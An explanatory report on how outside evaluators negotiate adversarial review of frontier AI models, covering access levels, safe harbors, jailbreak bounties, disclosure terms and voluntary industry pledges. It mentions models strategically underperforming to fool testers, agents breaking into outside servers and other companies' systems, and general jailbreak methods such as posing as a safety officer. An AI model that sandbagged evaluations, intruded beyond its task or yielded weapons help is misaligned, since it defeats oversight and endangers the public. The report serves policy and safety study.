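# Negotiated External Adversarial Review of AI Systems and Developers' Incentives to Take Part

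## What external adversarial review is and what an agreement on it must settle

External adversarial review of an AI system is testing by people outside the company that built it, who try to make the system fail or to disprove the company's claims about its safety. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. Developers, the companies that train and release AI models, test these models themselves before release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for private audits of these companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough, because close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts and a developer rushing to release a product is a poor judge of whether it is too risky to sell. An outside evaluator (also called an assessor, auditor or red-teamer) avoids these problems or has them to a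 lesser degree, but it must usually first negotiate with the developer over what it may see and publish.

### Red-teaming, capability evaluation, audit and incident investigation

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot. It has announced that it tests every version before release and that the chatbot will refuse to help anyone grow a dangerous virus. The developer's engineers already use the same model to write and run code.

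Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave or its safeguards fail. For example, a red-teamer might ask a chatbot for a virus protocol. If it refuses, she might ask again in another language, split the request into twenty harmless-looking pieces, or pose as a hospital safety officer. She hopes to find a method that works so that the developer can block it.

A capability evaluation measures what the model can do at its best, whether or not the product would refuse. The evaluator gives the model a few hundred laboratory problems, with refusals switched off if the developer allows it, and compares its score with that of trained virologists. The score also affects how much the red-teamer's discovery matters, because a hole in the safeguards is a small worry if the model can provide no more information than a textbook.

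An audit checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard, here the promise to test every version. The auditor may never interact with the chatbot. He compares the dates of the test reports and the training runs, and might find that the developer trained the version on sale again after the last test.

An incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong. For example, if a model working on a coding task breaks into a server outside the company overnight, investigators read the logs to establish what it did, what led it to do so, and why nobody noticed until morning.

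External adversarial review includes red-teaming by outsiders and outside audits that actively look for failures, but not audits that only confirm that the right documents exist. Capability evaluations and incident investigations supply evidence for both, and a single engagement often mixes several kinds of work. The vocabulary is also unsettled. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement of a model or the organization behind it, "verification" for confirming a particular claim, and "assessment" for either. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement the developer's expertise. Confirming a claim is less adversarial than trying to refute it, so terms written for confirmation may not be enough for adversarial review.

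### The main evaluators

Few organizations have the skills for this work. The names that recur are these:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how far models can carry out long tasks on their own, and it has also reviewed developers' risk reports, red-teamed one developer's internal monitoring and investigated an incident.
- Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while it covertly pursues some other goal.
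- Transluce, in its notice for the launch of the *AI Evaluator Forum*, a network of independent evaluators, describes itself as a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco that builds public technology for understanding AI systems.
- Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).
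- Commercial firms include the consultancy Accenture and the data company Scale AI. Scale AI, in *first independent model evaluator for the USAISI*, offered to test developers' models and leave it to each developer whether the US government's AI institute would see the results.
- Government institutes include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Ten governments and blocs, Kenya, Japan and the European Union among them, belong to the network that published the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

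Specialists work alongside them. SecureBio, a nonprofit, for example, tests models' knowledge of biology and how well their safeguards hold in that field.

### Why outsiders need the developer's consent

Anyone with an account can try to trick a chatbot that is already on sale, at least until the developer closes the account. Nearly all other adversarial review requires the developer's consent, because the developer holds the evidence. It has the weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that make up the model. Only the developer can run its unreleased models, including some that it may only ever use for its own research. It keeps the training records, the results of its own tests and the logs of what its models did, and it employs the people who remember why a safeguard works the way it does. In the imagined case, the developer must hand over the dates the auditor needs to compare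 and the logs the investigators need to read.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a partial exception. METR's public list marks each evaluation as either a partnership or done without company involvement. All the evaluations done without company involvement are of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish weights. All the listed evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are partnerships.

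Brundage and colleagues expect the dependence to grow. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house, and they already withhold details of how they think someone might misuse a model to cause harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because publication could help attackers. More capable models may also learn to underperform strategically, which a tester who sees only their answers would struggle to detect.

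All this gives the developer the stronger negotiating position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that allow external review typically use one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work.

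### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes three categories of access from software testing and adds two. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access gives a complete one. The first new category, de facto white-box access, lets a tester run any procedure on the model but not copy its weights. The second, outside-the-box access, covers everything around the model, such as documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

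The lowest level of access is the public interface. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system being examined. A failure found this way is real, but a clean result is much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the chatbot gives up the virus protocol once in every 10,000 attempts. The chance of missing it in *n* attempts is 0.9999ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent only after about 30,000 attempts, and public accounts limit how fast a tester can send queries. Even this estimate is optimistic, since it assumes that she is already asking in a way that sometimes works. When she gets no answer, she also cannot tell whether the model declined to give it, lacked the information, or had it but was blocked by a separate filter.

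The developer can remove that last uncertainty by giving the tester access without the safeguards. It supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse, and turns off the classifiers that screen prompts and answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still classes this as black-box access, but the tester can now estimate what the chatbot would give to somebody who had beaten every safeguard. She can also estimate how much the safeguards hold back by putting the same questions to both versions. Seeing the model's written reasoning helps her distinguish a refusal from a real limit on what it can do. She will probably still underestimate the model's capabilities, because a more skilful evaluator might get more out of it.

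Access to a model's weights and internals gives testers stronger tools. Gradients show how a small change in the input would shift the output, so a tester can compute an attack instead of guessing at one. Fine-tuning, which is brief further training on data the tester chooses, can restore an ability that safety training only suppressed. Even partial access saves work. With log-probabilities, the model's figures for how likely each next piece of text is, the tester can calculate the chance of one particular harmful answer without drawing thousands of samples, though not the chance of every possible wording of it. If the chatbot withstands all these tests, the developer's claim is much better supported, though no test proves that a dangerous ability is absent. Developers object that such access raises the risk of theft, and they have some reason to, since researchers have used log-probabilities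 to work out details of a model's architecture. Casper and colleagues answer that evaluators can run white-box tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's own servers.

The auditor of the imagined chatbot could not do his job with the weights alone, because he needs documents and people. Test records, source code, incident reports and interviews allow conclusions about the company as well as the model, such as whether it ran the tests it announced and whether anyone reads the alarms. The fullest version of this access is embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside the developer with access to internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) urges developers to begin such assessments now. Files alone are weak evidence if the developer selects them, so evaluators need to check them against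 live systems and what employees tell them.

Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used, because the same verdict means different things at different levels of access.

### The seven matters

An agreement has to settle seven matters before work begins: scope, access, personnel, payment, publication, disputes and the consequences of a bad finding. A developer can make the review meaningless by failing to honor the terms on any one of them.

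Scope determines which models, versions, risks and company practices the evaluator may examine. A developer can limit the review to the chatbot it sells and exclude a more capable model that only its own staff use. Even if the developer acts in good faith, the evaluator may test a version that differs from the released one. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on model access that a model may change so much in the last weeks before release that the evaluator ends up describing something no customer will ever use.

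Access means the levels above, plus time and a way to ask for more. A short deadline can make even generous access useless. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for tests of the Astra model before its release. SecureBio cut back its plans and in the end got four days, NPR reported. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 days. Charnock and colleagues write that in three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find the obvious weaknesses but lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

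Evaluators also need secrecy, because a developer that learns the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect both sides inadequately, especially evaluators.

A developer has a fair interest in who reviews its systems, because reviewers will see trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out in their paper on embedded assessments that even the International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's consent to the individual inspectors it sends there. But a veto over reviewers also lets a developer keep out the people most likely to find faults. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

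An evaluator can benefit from working with a developer without being paid. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but it does accept access and tokens, which let it use developers' models for free. It has disclosed that benefits of this kind give it an incentive to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies" (quoted by NPR). An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for its next job may soften a finding without being asked.

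The agreement divides control over publication between the parties. The evaluator has editorial control, which is the right to decide what its report concludes, and the developer has a redaction right, which lets it remove specified information, such as a working attack, before the report appears. Some agreements might add an exit clause that lets the developer withdraw before publication. If it does, the public learns at most that a review took place. A vague redaction right can also let the developer withhold findings, but less visibly, unless the evaluator is allowed to tell readers that the missing passages affected its conclusions.

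The developer and evaluator will disagree over whether a log is relevant, a redaction is justified, or a test went too far. If the developer makes the final decision on all of these, the evaluator cannot enforce its rights. The evaluator also needs a safe harbor, a promise that the developer will not sue it or close its accounts for testing within the agreed limits, because an evaluator that fears a lawsuit will test less. The parties should also settle in advance what happens if a court demands the evaluator's notes, since a US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach.

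The agreement must also settle what happens after a bad finding. It has to specify who receives the finding (a safety executive, the board, a regulator, or the public), whether the release waits, and whether the evaluator may return to check the repair. Without such terms, the developer can learn that a red-teamer got a virus protocol from its chatbot and still release the chatbot that same day.

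Whether a developer must keep to any of this depends on enforcement, meaning what happens if it refuses, obstructs or ignores a review. The cases below run from the least binding basis for review to the most binding. They begin with public pledges and terms of service, which a developer writes alone and can rewrite. Contracts with government institutes, nonprofits and commercial firms come next, followed by a European code of practice and American state laws, and then settlements and court orders.

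## Terms of service, safe harbors and bug bounties for uninvited testers

Most people who try to break a chatbot have no agreement with its developer except the one every customer accepts when opening an account. That agreement includes a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model, and terms of service, which make violating the policy a breach of contract. The developer can respond to a breach by closing the account or suing. Testers cannot change either document, but these are still the first terms of external review because they usually prohibit testing without the developer's permission.

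### How the user contract deters testing

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven developers as of March 2024. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited much of what red-teamers do, including jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A red-teamer who poses as a hospital safety officer to get a virus protocol would break such rules with her first message. Developers wrote the rules to stop criminals, but the rules also apply to testers who ask dangerous questions only to report the answers.

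The usual penalty was the loss of an account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to keep the researchers anonymous. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, who had found a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator. Midjourney gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Suspended researchers also lose any other work that depended on the account.

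Some researchers responded to the risk by choosing milder attacks than the ones that worried them most, or by telling only a few close colleagues what they had found. Many waited to see what happened to whoever went first. Much of the work focused on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could run on their own machines, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. The paper bases these observations on informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues. It acknowledges that this sample leaves out anyone the terms had scared away altogether, so nobody knows how much testing the terms prevented.

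Two US statutes add to the threat. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization or beyond what was authorized, and a developer could argue that a tester who breaks the usage policy has done that. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing the technical locks on copyrighted works. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the computer-fraud law, but companies can still sue them. The danger to AI researchers is largely inferred from older cases against security researchers. The closest AI example that Longpre and colleagues give is OpenAI's defense against a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, in which it alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence.

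Jonathan Weiss tried to remove the copyright threat by asking the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201, which the Office considers granting every three years. The exemption would have let researchers get past the locks on generative AI systems to look for bias and similar faults. The NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency that the Office must consult, supported the idea, but the Office refused in October 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that Suzy Wilson, an official at the Office, said the refusal implied no view of the research itself and that "it simply is not within the scope of 1201". According to the law firm OlarteMoure's *AI security research under DMCA*, the Office also concluded that an exemption would not solve the problems Weiss had identified. It would not have solved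 the most common one, account closure, because a developer can close an account without a copyright claim. The next round is due in 2027.

### The open letter and its two safe harbors

In March 2024 the researchers proposing a safe harbor published an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testing. More than 100 people had signed when it appeared, including the computer scientist Percy Liang, the journalist Julia Angwin and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). The Federation of American Scientists later put the number at over 350. The researchers asked for two separate promises in both the letter and their safe-harbor paper, because a tester can lose her account without being sued.

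Under the legal safe harbor, a developer promises not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. It treats the testing as authorized under the computer-fraud law and waives any claim under section 1201, along with the parts of its own terms that forbid the work. In return, the tester agrees to respect other users' privacy, damage nothing, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. But a company cannot shield anyone from prosecution, and in some places it is a crime to make a model produce certain images, even as a test.

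Under the technical safe harbor, the developer promises to make reasonable efforts not to suspend or restrict such testers' accounts, and to restore any account it closes by mistake.

The two promises differ in who decides which researchers qualify. Nobody decides in advance who qualifies for the legal promise. Protection depends on how the tester behaved, and she must be able to justify her conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of her good faith. Meta and Anthropic were the only judges under their policies at the time.

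Protecting testers' accounts requires deciding who qualifies before testing begins, because the developer's monitoring will flag a tester's prompts within minutes or days. Longpre and colleagues would let universities, government bodies or nonprofits decide. Each would issue access keys to researchers it trusted and take responsibility for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. A developer could still undermine this system by accepting only a few friendly partners, so they propose that the National AI Research Resource, a US program that shares computing and data with researchers, help choose the partners. A developer could instead select researchers itself if it published its criteria, gave reasons for refusals and let suspended researchers appeal.

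Before the paper was published, OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its safe harbor, which had covered only ordinary security research, to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues still found it unclear which activities this protected.

### Whether a safe harbor would also shelter abusers

The main objection is that anyone a developer catches asking for a virus protocol could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the challenge for a technical safe harbor is to tell honest testers from malicious ones without significantly burdening the developer.

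They have a good answer for the legal promise. A tester earns protection by obeying the law and the disclosure rules, which a court or the company checks afterward. Someone who sells the protocol or tries to use it has no protection. The risk of being sued for breach of contract also seems unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack.

The answer is weaker for account protection. Most of the harm from a virus protocol is done once the wrong person has read it, so a later finding of bad faith comes too late. If the developer has promised not to suspend researchers' accounts while it investigates them, an impostor gains time for more attempts. The appeals process avoids this by letting the developer suspend first and reinstate later, but an honest tester loses her account while she waits. Vetting in advance protects both sides better, although it excludes people whom no institution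 will vouch for, and some capable jailbreakers are hobbyists. The objection therefore calls for careful design of account protection, but it hardly justifies letting developers keep the right to sue. The existing bans are also risky, because they discourage honest testers from looking for flaws that criminals will look for anyway.

### Where a finding should go

Permission to test achieves little if testers have nowhere to send what they find. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), flaws mostly reached developers in private emails that led to no visible action, or appeared on social media, where anyone could copy them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Ruth Appel and colleagues, proposed a standard report form with the details a developer needs to reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. It also asked developers to run disclosure programs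 that would receive these reports and protect the people who sent them from lawsuits and bans. Models with similar training data or designs often share flaws, so a trick that defeats one developer's chatbot may well defeat another's. For this reason, the paper also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report on to every company it might concern and record what the companies did about it.

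*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents FLARE-AI, a website for reporting flaws in AI systems. A tester fills in six required fields, or up to 30 for a more detailed report, and chooses from a list of developers, security bodies and incident databases that the flaw may affect. Testers who find child sexual abuse material are instead directed to the authorities, because the law on such material makes no exception for good intentions. Zhu and colleagues had surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that they required different information and sorted harms into incompatible categories. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. When the site was released in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. It will save testers little work until the large developers agree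 to receive its reports.

### What developers offered in 2026

Developers also offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The public bounties largely exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty in March that covers problems such as malicious text that takes control of a customer's AI agent at least half the time, but not jailbreaks. Anthropic excludes them from its security bounty, and Google excludes them from the AI program described in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

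OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks in separate programs that researchers must apply to join. Both companies want universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful questions, and both use questions about biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five such questions from a fresh chat without triggering its moderation. In July OpenAI doubled the reward and made the program ongoing. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000, after maximums of $15,000 and then $25,000 in earlier rounds. Accepted testers also get free use of a copy of Anthropic's most advanced released model with its current safeguards on, so within the program they have permission for testing that the user contract prohibits.

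In exchange, testers agree to limits on what they may disclose. Participants in Anthropic's program may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one that it has already fixed. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. These terms are stricter than the custom in computer security, where a researcher typically waits a few months for a repair and then publishes.

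Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that these agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public. Both have reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, so they know the terms and would also gain from better ones. Secrecy is easy to defend before a repair, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. After the repair, the best argument for secrecy is that the same jailbreak might still work on a competitor's model. But then the competitor needs to know about it, and the agreements do not clearly allow the finder to tell anyone there. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that each developer grades submissions against undisclosed criteria. A developer that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a motive to grade low, and the finder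 cannot show the work to anyone else for a second opinion.

A tester's legal position outside the paid programs has changed little since the open letter. Anthropic's security policy of May 2026 still gave the company "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, the wording that Longpre and colleagues had criticized two years before. HackerOne (2026), which hosts Anthropic's bounties, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that January, but each company chooses whether to adopt it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers who stay out of the bounties have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons, which is slightly too strong in Anthropic's case because its security policy gives an email address for jailbreaks. But the policy also places jailbreaks outside the program, so someone who writes to that address cannot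 be sure that the promise not to sue covers her.

Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer less. Google says a bounty is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it asks users to report them through buttons in the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to explain how a jailbreak worked and no acknowledgment that anyone had received the report. They also dispute Google's reason, since some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. SpaceXAI takes reports by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers stay silent partly for fear of lawsuits, because answering a warning creates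 a record that a victim's lawyers could later use to show negligence. They have no direct evidence that this was SpaceXAI's reason.

Anthropic has shown that more open terms are possible. In the summer of 2026 it set up a program for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone may submit one without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and warn other developers whose models have the same weakness, though Anthropic pays nothing. The US government had cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly over such a jailbreak, and Anthropic announced the program as the government lifted its restrictions (Quartz, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic is open about cyberattacks and secretive about biology, and the timing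 supports them. Anthropic could justify withholding a virus protocol on the grounds that nobody can recall it, whereas software companies can patch the holes a cyberattack uses. That difference would not justify withholding every account of how a tester once obtained the protocol.

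## Public pledges: the 2023 White House commitments, Seoul and the 2026 Accord

In a public pledge, the developer makes the promises, usually at a government's request, whereas in terms of service the tester makes them. Three pledges mention testing by outsiders: the commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. All three are voluntary, so they constrain a developer only if they are worded precisely enough for others to notice when the developer breaks them.

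### What the companies promised about outside testing

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. According to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), the government announced that the companies would have their systems tested internally and externally before release. The text of the commitments, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is looser. Under a heading that mentions "internal and external red-teaming", the companies commit only to *developing* a red-teaming regime for major public releases, "including drawing on independent domain experts". The clause sets no minimum amount of outside testing and does not require it to finish before release. A company could arguably comply by hiring two outside experts for an afternoon.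 The companies also promised to publish the results of the adversarial testing they used to judge whether a model was fit to release, but they gave the outside experts no right to publish anything themselves.

The scope clause released the signatories from much of this. It covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current best, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model as capable as GPT-4 without triggering the promise. Models used only by a company's own staff were also exempt, because they were not publicly released. That September, eight more companies signed a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). It covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, which brought in companies behind the frontier. But it made red-teaming subject to "contractual obligations", and companies had to attend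 to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Each company negotiates its own contracts and would be the first to judge which dangers were relevant.

Sixteen companies signed at Seoul, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists others added by February 2025. They promised more about their own conduct than the 2023 signatories had. Each promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. Their commitment on outside evaluation was weaker. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which companies "will" assess risks but "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". A company can consider results without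 commissioning any, and it decides what is appropriate. Another clause has companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing risk, so a developer that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. The strongest commitment to outside testing is in the preamble, where companies affirm that they will implement current best practices, including external red-teaming for severe and novel threats. The preamble does not qualify this with "as appropriate", but it also does not specify how much testing best practice requires.

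The 2026 Accord drops these qualifiers. Each company commits to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. But while the companies promised attacks on models in 2023, the Accord's auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This would be adversarial review if the auditor tried to get a dangerous request past the controls, but not if it only read the company's records of its own tests.

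### The DEF CON event

The 2023 commitments let each company choose its testers, but a public contest that summer admitted almost anyone willing to queue. The White House had announced in May that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several other developers would open their models to testing at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, ran the contest in August with the nonprofits Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. More than 2,200 people each had 50 minutes at a laptop to try to make chatbots from eight developers state falsehoods, show bias or reveal a hidden credit card number. They did not know whose model they were attacking. The developers had agreed to take part under the principles of responsible disclosure, under which flaws are fixed before they are made public. Humane Intelligence published a report on the results in 2024.

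The contest showed that developers will accept strangers as testers when the government asks and their competitors accept too. It was less suited to finding severe flaws. If each of the 2,200 participants took one turn, they supplied roughly 230 hours of testing per model, but each turn was too short to build an elaborate attack, and testers had access only to a chat window. Researchers at the institute Data & Society, who studied the event, warned against treating red-teaming as a complete answer to AI's harms. The developers also had not publicly promised to delay or withdraw a model because of what the contestants found.

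### How well companies kept the earlier pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two authors separately scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. They disagreed in a quarter of cases, which the whole group then settled. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

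Eight of the 16 companies earned the point for external red-teaming: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Amazon and Microsoft earned the point for internal red-teaming but not for external. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk the commitments list. Companies did about as badly on the related promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 percent, with eight scoring zero.

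These figures measure published evidence, which may differ from what companies did. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing scored zero. Because Wang and colleagues credited any evidence that met a minimum standard, modest outside testing could earn the same point as giving experts months of access. The scores also cannot show that the pledge caused any testing. Companies in the first group of signatories averaged 69 percent and those in the second averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the first group scored higher because its existing practices were closer to the commitments. They also blame the pledge's design, since the White House created no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept their promises.

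The most visible Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 frameworks that did exist. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a higher standard than anything the companies had accepted at Seoul. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A company that adopted the best practice from across the 12 frameworks would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall was in measures that at least one developer had already promised. Most companies qualified important steps, such as pausing development,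 with "may consider" or with "as appropriate", a phrase carried over from the pledge. Some had weakened their frameworks in later versions without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for companies' internal work than for outsiders trying to hold the companies to account.

A few companies promised more than the Seoul commitments required. By 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commission outside reviews of whether they were following their own safety frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Six companies made a similar promise in the 2026 Accord.

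### The Accord's four layers

President Trump signed the one-page Accord with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, after reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had, however, signed the 2023 White House commitments and those made at Seoul.

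The Accord begins with internal controls. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they follow human intentions) during both training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not enter technical systems in unintended ways. Because the duty begins in training, it covers models that the 2023 commitments missed, such as one that breaks into an outside server before any customer has used it.

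An internal team then checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. Because this team works for the company, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they report. The National Law Review points out that banks and other regulated businesses already use much the same arrangement, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls.

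The board committee is the Accord's most useful addition, because neither earlier pledge specified who inside the company had to hear an outsider's findings. A safety executive who receives a bad report shortly before a launch may have strong reasons to keep it quiet, whereas directors can overrule the managers who want to launch. But the Accord does not specify what the committee must do about a serious finding, or whether a release must wait until the problem is fixed.

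The Accord also has no standard for the audit. The company decides what "operating as intended" means. If a developer designs a filter to stop nine in ten requests for a virus protocol, and it does, the filter is operating as intended and an auditor could approve it even though the tenth request succeeds. The National Law Review notes that the Accord also prescribes no auditor qualifications, test of independence, testing method or reporting requirement, and that companies need not publish the results. The company can therefore choose and pay its auditor, decide what the auditor sees, and summarize the findings for the public itself. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could fill some of these gaps, but the companies under audit would be the ones writing those standards.

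No federal agency supervises the Accord, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name its members or explain how it would work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the Accord as "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

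The signatories started from different positions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and the company announced an agreement with Accenture two weeks before the signing, so the Accord cannot have produced that agreement. OpenAI had said that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators, and it links its contracts with four of them to the Accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI accepted the same duty to find an auditor. The Accord sets no deadline and does not require a company to name its choice, so a company could delay for years and still claim that it intended to comply.

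### Do pledges lead to law or delay it?

Supporters of pledges can point out that later commitments and laws built on earlier pledges. The preamble to the Seoul commitments repeats the 2023 list almost item by item, from red-teaming to research on society's greatest challenges, and calls the items best practices. The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul then became part of binding rules, and companies that had already written a framework could hardly argue that writing one was impossible. As Stelling and colleagues describe, developers can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such frameworks, and California requires large frontier developers to publish theirs. California can also fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

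Critics worry that a pledge makes a law seem unnecessary. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. The pledges' wording on legislation has also become weaker. In 2023 the White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations and said that managing the risks would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. The Accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. By then AI agents had broken into real companies, so the case for binding rules was presumably stronger than in 2023. NPR took the Accord as a signal that there would be no government regulation for now.

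It is hard to show that a pledge prevented a law, because nobody can observe what a legislature would otherwise have done. The 2023 commitments did not stop President Biden from imposing mandatory requirements by executive order a few months later. The next administration rescinded the order but left the commitments in place.

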